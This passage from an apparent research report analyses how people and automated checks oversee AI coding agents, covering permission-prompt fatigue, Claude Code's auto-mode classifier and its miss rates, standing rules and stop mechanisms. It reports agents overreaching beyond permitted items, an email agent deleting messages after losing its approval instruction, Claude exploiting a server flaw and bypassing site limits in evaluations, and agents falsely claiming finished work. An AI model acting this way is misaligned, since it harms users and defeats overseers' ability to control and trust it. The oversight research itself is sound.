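These figures assume that each test goes to a different person. Ten answers from one developer contain less information than one answer from each of ten developers, because a careless person tends to be careless every time. If each person gets ten tests and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of tests rises from 105 to about 295 per group, but each group needs only 30 people.

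False refusals are easier to measure because safe prompts are plentiful. Telling a false refusal rate of 3% from one of 0.5% takes about 430 safe prompts per group, or somewhat more if each person answers several. Each tester in Anthropic's late group had answered at least 50 ordinary prompts before the dangerous one. If the vendor recorded those answers, it may already have the data to show whether the testers became worse at telling dangerous prompts from safe ones or less willing to refuse.

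Judging one person takes much longer than judging a group. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people and the rest from chance. They recommend at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 159 tests per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, when most screeners scored so high that the tests could hardly distinguish between them. A developer tested once every working day would need more than seven months to reach 159 tests, and her agent would probably be running on a different model by then.

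Short tests can also make *d*′ infinite, as happens when a developer catches none of her ten planted actions and her catch rate is zero. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard correction that adds a half to the number of catches and one to the number of planted actions, which raises her catch rate from zero to 4.5%.

### Following the same people from their first session

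A better study of experience would follow the same people from their first session with an agent. Suppose a company is about to give 1,000 developers access to an agent. It could randomly divide them into four groups and give each group access three months after the previous one. When the last group starts, the others will have three, six and nine months of experience. Everyone will then be using the same model, and apart from their experience, the groups will differ only by chance.

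A single group can't provide this comparison, because each person's experience grows over time. Like Yu and colleagues' study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) tried to separate the effects of experience and date statistically for people who review agents' code. It found that approval rose with experience but hardly changed with the date. Such results depend heavily on the statistical model's assumptions. Staggering people's start dates would make those assumptions matter much less.

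The company should move all four groups to a new model on the same day and record the model version with every action. It should also draw planted actions at random from one large pool and never show anyone the same test twice. The tests would then be equally difficult on average every month, even if the agent's own mistakes became rarer or subtler.

Within each group, researchers should again assign developers at random, half to start under manual approval and half under the automated check. Developers could change the setting later, but researchers should compare them by the setting they were assigned. If careless people are more likely to leave manual approval, comparing developers by the setting they chose would mix the effect of the setting with differences between the people who chose it. Random assignment would also show how much of the rise in interruptions comes from the setting,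 which Anthropic's published figures can't show.

Developers who auto-approve don't see planted prompts. If researchers left these developers out, the catch rate could look steady while most dangerous actions ran without anyone checking them. The tests should also appear as fake actions in the agent's visible activity, and count as misses if nothing stops them within a set time. Researchers should report what the person caught separately from what the automated check caught. Once a quarter, everyone could also spend a day under manual approval, so that differences in the catch rate that day would reflect the people rather than their settings.

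Some developers will stop using the agent. The researchers should still invite them to the quarterly test days, and compare their first-month results with those of the developers who kept using it. Comparing each developer's later results with their own first month keeps early differences between the two groups from being mistaken for learning, but it can't show how those who stopped would have developed if they had continued.

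Such a study would have to be fairly large. If the catch rate fell from 17% to 5% under one default and stayed at 17% under the other, researchers would need about 260 planted actions in each period, early and late, under each default to detect the difference. If each person took one test per period and 40% of people left, about 430 would have to start under each default, or 860 in all. Only a vendor or a large employer could run a study of that size, and a vendor would have a commercial interest in the result. The result would be more convincing if independent researchers chose the tests and published their analysis plan in advance.

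### A proposed test of human approval in finance

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, proposes a way for financial firms to test whether human approval is more than a formality. For each agent, the firm would keep a standard record of what the agent may do, how independently it works, and the evidence that it stays within its limits.

The proposal has five levels of autonomy, from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action and can see exactly which account, file or other resource it will affect. For example, a loan agent might check an applicant's credit and income but pause before each change to the bank's systems. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

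To claim T2, a firm needs logs showing that reviewers take time over their decisions, sometimes edit the agent's proposals and sometimes reject them. If reviewers approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3, even if the software requires approval. The firm would also check the quality of a sample of past reviews, and plant clearly wrong but harmless proposals to see whether reviewers catch them.

The planted proposals are the most valuable part of this evidence. If reviewers were judged only by the logs, a careful reviewer of an excellent agent could fail because she rightly approves nearly everything, and a careless one could pass by rejecting a few proposals at random. But the proposed method counts the rejection rate as evidence without separating out mistaken rejections, so a reviewer might do well on the planted proposals by rejecting too much.

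At T3, the firm would test how well a person takes over. It would record whether the agent asks for help at the right moments, how long the person takes to respond and regain competent control, what information she receives, and what the agent does in the meantime. The time she takes resembles the stopping delay, but it is measured from when the agent asks for help. A run that goes wrong without the agent noticing would need a separate test.

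The draft acknowledges that nobody yet knows which results should count as a pass, and that firms would need labour protections and safeguards against using the tests to punish people. It also does not establish whether such tests predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real work. The covert tests at the airport suggest they can, at least for X-ray images.

In the draft's two worked examples, the evidence expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially. If a team handles 1,000 approvals a day and 1% of them are planted tests, it will collect 105 tests in about eleven working days. That is enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about ten percentage points, but each member of a 20-person team will have had only about five tests.

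## Replacing routine approvals with automated checks and standing rules

If tests with planted dangerous commands show that developers approve most of them, the employer can try to make developers more attentive or leave routine approvals to an automated check or standing rules. A check or rules would free people's attention, but oversight improves only if the replacement stops at least as many harmful actions as people did. It improves further if people spend the freed attention on cases that the check and the rules get wrong.

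### How auto mode decides on an action

Claude Code's auto mode combines standing rules with an automated check. If the agent on the invoice task tries to delete a folder of old invoices from the shop's cloud storage, Claude Code first applies any standing rule that covers the action. However, according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as a rule that allows any Python program, because they would let the most damaging commands bypass the check. Narrow permissions, such as one for the test suite, stay in force.

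If no rule applies, Claude Code lets the agent read files and make most edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review and undo later. Nearly everything else goes to the check, including the deletion in this example.

The check is a language model that works in two stages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from 25 March 2026, describes a quick filter that leans towards blocking, followed by a slower review of whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and adding the slower review reduced that to 0.4%. The review also led to more misses. In 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true two-stage rate could plausibly be anywhere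 from about 9% to 30%.

The check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and hostile text on a web page can't influence the check directly. But the check may lack facts it needs. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the check can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it.

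Users can lift some of the built-in prohibitions, but only by naming the action. In Anthropic's example, Claude may force-push a particular branch, which can overwrite the code's shared history, if the user asks for that, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo". A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the check will treat it as a reason to block the action. Claude Code may lose that message when it shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a standing rule for anything that must never happen.

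If the check blocks the deletion, Claude receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The developer gets a notification but doesn't have to decide anything. Permission prompts return only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Auto mode resumes as soon as she approves the action in the prompt.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working rather than stop for clarifying questions. It therefore reduces check-ins as well as permission prompts.

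Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan and advised people to keep using it in isolated environments. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported that on 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would also default to auto mode a week later, which brings the check to many people who don't write code. By November, terminal and code-editor sessions started in auto mode on nearly every plan, although the documentation still warned against using it to replace review of sensitive operations.

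### What people add to the check

Anthropic's main evidence for the new default was an experiment in which paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check blocked 89%. Unlike the testers' catch rate, the check's block rate didn't fall as sessions went on.

Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused six that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

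| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. If a command had to pass both the check and a tester, the two would together catch 943 out of 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Each additional catch would require about 175 people to sit through a whole session of prompts.

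If the check's misses and the testers' misses had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the check. They refused only six, which is unlikely to be chance, so those commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too. This overlap is a weakness, because a second line of defence is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first.

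Because the testers and the check judged the same commands separately, the experiment doesn't show how people behave when they know a check has already approved something. Anthropic also hasn't published how often the check would have blocked the testers' harmless commands. The 0.4% rate it measured in March came from its own staff's commands and an earlier version of the check.

Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that neither objection is likely to reverse it for obviously dangerous commands. Having a person also click through prompts for those commands adds almost nothing.

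### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work, using the flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that a model had graded for harm. Serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

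This comparison is closer to real life than the experiment, but it is much weaker evidence about cause. Auto mode was still optional, so users had chosen their setting. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves, and some customers switch back to manual review for such work. If many users did this, manual sessions would contain more serious accidents simply because they included more high-stakes work. Other differences could make manual approval look safer. For example, auto mode sessions probably contain more actions, and so more chances for something to go wrong.

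The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. At Anthropic's rates, about six of the manual sessions and seven of the auto mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm, so auto mode would be no safer. If the systems flagged the same share of both, such harm would be less than half as common in auto mode. Anthropic hasn't published how many sessions of each kind there were or how many its systems flagged.

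It also hasn't reported how often human graders agreed with the model. Many users had written rules that switched most prompts off, so some of the "manual approval" sessions may have involved little manual approval. Because auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, part of its advantage may come from checking commands that nobody was checking before. That would be a real improvement over rules that switch prompts off, but it wouldn't show that auto mode is better than a person who reads the prompts.

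### Why another test found that the check missed 81%

The first independent test of auto mode produced a far worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or cancelling stale computing jobs. Many of the requests were deliberately vague, like "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each task, the researchers defined exactly which items the agent was allowed to touch and placed very similar forbidden items next to them.

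The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these went beyond the permitted items. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 run (81%). Of the 142, 51 were of a kind that auto mode doesn't review, but it also missed 64 of the 91 it did review (70%). It blocked 32% of the permitted actions it reviewed. Agents completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

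Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the 17% from March, because they deliberately made their tasks ambiguous. In a later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's checks approved 54% of the actions that went too far, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

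Of these 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. When the agent tried to delete a colleague's files, the check approved the deletion.

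The results are best understood as showing what happens when users don't state their limits, as is common when people give instructions. The test could be called unfair because nobody could work out the limit from the request alone, but the colleague's files would still be lost.

Yang and colleagues next added one statement of scope to each request, such as whose files the agent could delete, and submitted the same actions again. Across the three products, the miss rate fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms also became rarer. When the agents redid the tasks from the beginning with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Claude Code finished 94% of tasks correctly, up from 25%.

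Using a more capable model for the check was a poor substitute. It did not improve results for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused every request that reached the slower review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

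The statements of scope came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Real users would forget some limits and describe others badly. Yang and colleagues didn't test how much protection a partial statement gives.

Taken together, the published miss rates for Claude Code's check depend mostly on what kind of harm the testers chose:

| Harmful actions | Share missed |
|---|---|
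| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out (March) | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the check | 7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands (August) | 11% |
| 52 real cases of Claude going too far (March) | 17% |
| 24 actions beyond the permitted items (Yang and colleagues) | 54% |
| 142 actions beyond the permitted items (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |

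The rows also differ in model and version, and 24 actions is a small sample. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 again, the number of misses was 10 one time and 16 another. The pattern is still plausible, because a check that sees only the request and the command can recognise an attempt to send passwords to a stranger more easily than an attempt to delete the wrong person's files.

So no single number describes how safe auto mode is, because its overall miss rate depends on the mix of harmful actions. Suppose the check misses 54% of harmful actions that involve unstated limits and 11% of those that are clearly dangerous. If a fifth of a developer's harmful actions involved unstated limits and the rest were clearly dangerous, it would miss about 20% overall. If four fifths involved unstated limits, it would miss about 45%. Nobody has published the real mix.

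Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to attack agents by hiding malicious instructions in material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's current models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average in the same test without the check and the prompts. The models already resisted nearly all the attacks, so the test can measure very little of what the check adds.

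A person also has the greatest advantage over the check when a limit is unstated. The developer who asked for the clean-up knows that she meant her own files. Testers in Anthropic's experiment had no such private knowledge, so the experiment probably understates what a project's owner could contribute. The owner can use that knowledge only if someone asks her or she states the limit beforehand, and auto mode encourages the agent to ask less. Spending less effort on approving commands and more on writing a precise request would therefore suit the way the check works.

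### Rules that postpone the decision

Standing rules seem to let people state their limits once and for all. Ting Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment with 18 agent actions, seven of which overreached. The 113 participants were split into three groups. The first had to approve each action individually. In the second, a model let routine actions run and passed the rest to the participant. The third wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

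| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules written by the user | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for differences between the actions and their order, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who had to approve every action, with a plausible range of 8 to 32. They also blocked about 15 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

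The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision to them each time. Most overreaching actions therefore triggered a prompt, and participants approved two thirds of those. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, participants had approved 133 by hand, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

Both actions that read private information were overreaching, so a rule of "never" would have stopped them without blocking any legitimate action in that category. But 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask" for it, and they then approved 32 of the 46 requests. Had they chosen "never", the group would have blocked 53% of overreaching actions, about the same as with automated review, instead of 40%. They couldn't have known in advance that both actions would be overreaching, and someone who expects to need a bank statement now and then has a good reason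 to choose "ask".

It is less clear why these participants approved so much more than the others, who approved 40% to 46% of the same seven actions. Some of the difference arose because people who were strict about private information had often chosen "never", which left the more relaxed ones to answer those prompts. But that can't explain why more overreaching actions ran in the group overall. Having written rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups felt about equally in control, which fits that idea but doesn't establish it. The groups were also not perfectly comparable, because Yan recruited extra participants only for the group with rules.

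Many developers who use Claude Code make almost the opposite mistake from Yan's participants, who wrote their rules before seeing any prompts from the agent and left every decision to be made case by case. These developers wrote their rules after a long series of prompts, and let the agent run any code in entire programming languages without approval. Neither group's rules separated dangerous actions from safe ones.

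Some people write rules for important decisions. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and all its contents, and leave the rest to the automated check. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve emails and Slack messages. These rules are narrow and easy to state, and they cover actions that are hard to undo. Both companies appear in Anthropic's marketing, so they are probably more careful than most.

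### Attention behind a check

An automated check changes which requests people see as well as how many. If it filters out harmless requests, fewer prompts should mean less habituation and fatigue, and a larger share of the remaining prompts should deserve refusal. People might then review each prompt more carefully, or they might relax because they assume the check would have stopped anything truly dangerous.

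Yan's experiment offers a small test, because one group of participants had a model review actions first. The model passed on all seven overreaching actions and only three harmless ones, so 70% of this group's prompts deserved refusal, compared with 39% for people asked to review every action. Yet the group with automated review approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the filtering made people more careful. Overreach was already common in both groups' prompts, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a check took dangerous actions from very rare to fairly common among the prompts people see.

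The effect of an automated check depends heavily on what happens after it flags an action. Yan's automated review flagged every overreaching action, but nearly half of them still ran because the review could only prompt the participant. Claude Code's check blocks the action and has the agent try another approach. This difference probably explains more of auto mode's advantage than any improvement in human attention would.

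People who use auto mode seem to turn their attention to other things. Magnussen says that employees "don't have to monitor their agents for hours on end anymore", and Kai Zhou at Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning. Because people can't interrupt an agent while they sleep, oversight then consists of the instructions given beforehand, the standing rules, the automated check and the review of the result. That may be enough for an agent that improves a measurable score in an isolated environment, but not for one with access to customers' data. Unattended work also leaves more finished work for reviewers, whose capacity is limited.

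The check's own alarms may also cause alert fatigue. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that the check performs as it did in Anthropic's March tests. Out of 100,000 actions, the check would block 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 400 harmless ones. Most blocks would therefore be false alarms, with only about one in six justified, though that is still far better than permission prompts, of which only one in 1,000 would matter.

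According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the check lacks information about the user's systems. This is probably true, and a developer will learn it quickly. But when three blocks in a row bring back a permission prompt, the developer may assume it's another false alarm and approve the action to get the agent moving again.

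## Choosing the moments when a person decides

After several false alarms, a developer may have too little attention left for the permission prompt that needs it, and approve it without checking. The agent's questions, its plans for trivial jobs and colleagues' pull requests use up the same attention. Her agent's safety therefore depends partly on how many decisions she has to make and when.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

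*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two guards, programs that decide which of an agent's actions to send to a person. One sends five actions a day and the other sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth request, the second guard's reviewer may be approving out of habit, while the first guard's reviewer still reads every request, so the second guard may be less safe than it looks.

Turan turned this idea into a simulation. A language model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen score run automatically, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer, who stops a dangerous action with probability

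*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

Here *n* is the number of actions she has reviewed so far, and *C* is her capacity, the number she can review before she starts to tire. With a capacity of 25, she stops every dangerous action among the first 25. Her reliability then drops by two percentage points with each review, reaching 50% at the 50th and its floor of 20% at the 65th.

Turan hand-labelled 125 actions of the kind coding agents take and counted 83 of them as dangerous. The simulation then varied the share that went to the reviewer:

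| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send her | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending fewer actions to the reviewer helps because those that skip review mostly have low risk scores, so she reaches the dangerous ones earlier, when she is less tired. Reviewing less therefore makes the system safer only if the score is reasonably good at selecting what to skip. If the 36% of actions that skipped review were instead chosen at random, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would see 80 actions and stop about 65% of the dangerous ones among them, or 41% of all the dangerous ones. If she reviewed all 125, she would stop about 48%, since even a tired reviewer in this model catches one in five dangerous actions. Turan's figure for full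 review is a little worse, presumably because more of the dangerous actions came late in the list.

These results come from a simulation. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to real people, and presents the result as a consequence of that assumption. The simulated reviewer never recovers with rest, although the participants in Vance and colleagues' experiments partly did. It also makes no mistakes at first, whereas Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. The set of actions is small and deliberately full of difficult cases, and two thirds of the actions are labeled dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The labels are also debatable. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in different roles, it called 87 of them safe as a "pragmatic" reviewer but only 45 as a "cautious" one.

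So a company can't use the percentages to decide how many prompts to show. The earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile treated time as the only downside of an inspection. The model adds another, because an inspection also uses attention that a later, more dangerous action may need.

That attention could run out quickly. Suppose a developer can make 25 careful decisions a day and her agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day. If 0.8% of those calls are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its public API, reviewing all 16 would leave her nine careful decisions for plans, questions and finished changes. If she ran four such agents, she would face 64 irreversible actions a day, more than she could review carefully however well the prompts were designed.

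### Five places to put a decision

| Decision point | What the person can see | What she can still undo | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The intended approach, before any surprises | Everything, since nothing has happened yet | Users often reject plans, but nobody has measured the harm prevented |
| Check-in | A question, with whatever context the agent includes | Whatever depends on her answer | Developers want check-ins, and pauses can save time |
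| Irreversible action | The exact action, but often not the facts that make it dangerous | Nothing, once she approves | Experiments on permission prompts |
| Finished result | The outcome, which she can test | Anything reversible, at the cost of redoing it | Studies of code review |
| Later audit | The full record and perhaps the consequences | Usually little, though she can prevent a repeat | Audits have found incidents that went unnoticed at the time |

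A misunderstanding is easiest to correct in the plan. On the invoice task, the developer might notice that the plan doesn't include checking who owns an invoice, and she can add that in one sentence. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy, which is consistent with Claude Code users rejecting 39% of plans. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers were also least willing to hand over planning. 34% gave agents a high degree of autonomy in planning, compared with 53% in testing. But a plan can't include what the agent hasn't discovered yet, such as that the folder it will later try to clear holds the only copy of last year's invoices.

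A check-in can deal with such discoveries if the agent recognises them as a reason to stop. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to when instructions were ambiguous. Developers tended to want check-ins for the kinds of problems that had made them intervene. Of those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked for, 59% wanted a check-in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others. Of those who had stepped in over wasted time or money, 63% wanted one when costs exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the others. There was no such link for risky commands. People seem to ask for check-ins where agents have annoyed them before, which may not be where an agent could do the most damage.

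Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. The company cites Claude's higher rate of check-ins on complex tasks as a sign that the training works. Auto mode discourages such pauses, so a developer who wants to hear about ambiguities may have to say so in her request.

### When pauses save time

Agents can also pause at scheduled points, whether or not they are uncertain. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people use existing agents for jobs like booking travel and processing invoices. If the result was wrong, participants usually stepped through the history from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything that followed. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

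Frequent pauses shorten this search but take time themselves. A simplified version of the model that Zhou and colleagues built shows the trade-off. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability *q*, that a check takes *t* seconds, and that inspecting one step and redoing one step take *w* seconds together. With a check every *k* steps, the checks cost *t*/*k* seconds per step. When something goes wrong, the person has to inspect about half of the interval and the agent has to redo about half, which costs *kw*/2 seconds. The total per step is roughly

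*t*/*k* + *qkw*/2,

and it is lowest when *k* = √(2*t*/(*qw*)).

If a check takes 15 seconds, *w* is 25 seconds and one step in eight goes wrong, the best interval is about three steps. If the agent becomes ten times as reliable, the interval grows to about ten steps. An eight-step shopping task would then need only one check, at the end.

Zhou and colleagues tested their full model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 13.54% less time on average when the model chose the pauses than when participants checked only at the end (229 seconds versus 265). Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the pauses. Each check was also 38% quicker, because people had to consider only the most recent steps.

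Nearly all of the time saved came from mistakes early in the task, where pauses cut the time by about 29%. Pauses saved about 2% for mistakes in the middle and added 4.5% for late ones. These results support checking the plan and the first few steps more than they support pausing at regular intervals.

The study measured time, and every mistake in it could be corrected, so it can't show where to put a check against an irreversible mistake such as deleting a customer database. The simulated agent also got 87.5% to 93% of its steps right, so only about one run in three would be free of mistakes. A developer with a more reliable agent would gain less from pausing it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems should require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate people think the agent is.

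### The last moment and afterwards

A person needs to decide on an irreversible action before it runs, but the prompt may leave out a fact they need to make that decision. In Hossain and colleagues' study, for example, volunteers couldn't tell from an ordinary prompt that a file called report.csv held raw invoice data.

*SEAM* (2026) also tested this kind of question on the agents themselves. Agents operating a computer reached a page where they had to confirm an action, and some first had to answer whether it should go ahead. The question reduced harmful confirmations by 17 to 27 percentage points when the page showed the fact that made the action harmful, but it changed almost nothing when the agent had read that fact several steps earlier, in the email containing the request. People may respond differently, but a developer is often worse placed to judge the action than the agent, because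 she may never have opened the email. A useful prompt would show her the relevant line from the email next to the action.

Once the agent has finished, a developer can test the work and see the whole result, but large results are hard to judge. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found it difficult to review large changes or changes across several files, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Sixty-nine per cent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents produce. The agent's own account can also mislead a reviewer. Forty-one per cent of developers often met agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

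A later audit gives reviewers more time and lets them consider what happened afterwards. It is usually too late to prevent the harm, but it can lead to a new standing rule, without which the same mistake may keep happening. Only 20% of the surveyed developers logged or audited what their agents did. An audit can also miss incidents in records it doesn't cover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a January incident, which the company identified only after finding more transcripts in August.

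When a person should decide on an action depends partly on whether it can be undone, and a developer can make some actions reversible. If the shop's cloud storage keeps deleted files for thirty days, she can review the deletion of old invoices after the work is finished. If it doesn't, she has to decide beforehand. Turning on that setting once may save her dozens of careful decisions. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were requests for agents whose work is bounded, observable or reversible.

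### What an interruption needs

People can also step in at unplanned moments. In the same survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. This protects them only if they can see the problem, have time to react and have a working way to stop the agent.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she approved. According to Fortune (2026), she had tried it on a small "toy" set of emails before running it on her whole inbox. The larger inbox filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that the agent then compressed its record of the session to keep running,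 and lost her instruction to wait for approval.

The agent started deleting emails. In screenshots described by Willison (2026), she asks what is going on at 6:00 p.m., writes "Do not do that" a minute later, and is typing in capitals by 6:03, while the agent's commands keep appearing in the chat. She couldn't use her phone to stop the agent and had to run to the computer that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

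Yue noticed the problem within minutes and knew what she wanted to happen, but she had no way to stop the agent from where she was. Her messages only gave the model more text to respond to, whereas ending the processes shut the program down regardless of what the model would have done next. The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends stop mechanisms of this second kind, which run outside the agent's reasoning and which the agent can't tamper with. Like her later messages, Yue's original instruction existed only in the conversation, whereas a standing rule against deleting emails would have survived the compression.

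Yue called it a "rookie mistake", although her job is to make AI systems behave as intended. This is a single case that became public only because she posted about it, but it shows that a good record on a small test can be a poor guide to performance on a much larger job.

Most people are also not looking at the screen when something goes wrong. If a developer glances at her agent every ten minutes, her first chance to notice a mistake will come, on average, five minutes after it happens. An agent that acts every five seconds will have taken another 60 actions by then. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, six of the eight people said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control.

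Even a stop that works can come too late. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

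A stop button would hardly have helped with the form, because submitting it takes one action. Someone watching would have had a few seconds to react, and during an automated evaluation there may be nobody watching. Protection has to come earlier, from a limit on what the agent can reach. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

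### Whether the law should require approval

In its February study, Anthropic advises governments not to require a person to approve every action. It argues that such rules would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that policy should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

Good evidence supports the first part of this argument, though that part also suits Anthropic commercially. People approve most dangerous commands when harmless ones surround them. The second part is harder to apply. Yue could see every command and had a chat window open, so a lenient inspector might have judged that she was in a position to intervene. Such a rule would have to specify how quickly and from where a person must be able to stop the agent, and include a test of whether the stop works.

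The advice may also apply less well outside programming. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it, compare versions and review it before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so regulators in those fields shouldn't assume that the habits of Claude Code users will carry over.

The Singapore Consensus agrees that nobody can approve each step of a long task. It recommends graduated autonomy, under which people decide at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Organisations would relax these requirements only as the agent proves reliable. This puts more of the burden of proof on whoever deploys the agent than Anthropic's recommendation does. It also differs from Claude Code's current default, auto mode, which applies from a new user's first session.

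Graduated autonomy works best for common, reversible actions. An agent rarely builds a long enough record on severe actions to justify checking them less, so a company that follows the recommendation strictly would have to keep requiring approval for them more or less permanently.

Critics of lighter oversight worry more about whether the person overseeing an agent can still do it well. If Mitchell and colleagues are right that prolonged use of agents wears down vigilance and skill, people may have a working stop button but no longer recognise when to press it. Wu and colleagues conclude that as agents take on more of the coding, the challenge is to support the developers who supervise them. In their survey, 83% of respondents said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Keeping track of changes across files,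 sessions or agents was among the hardest.

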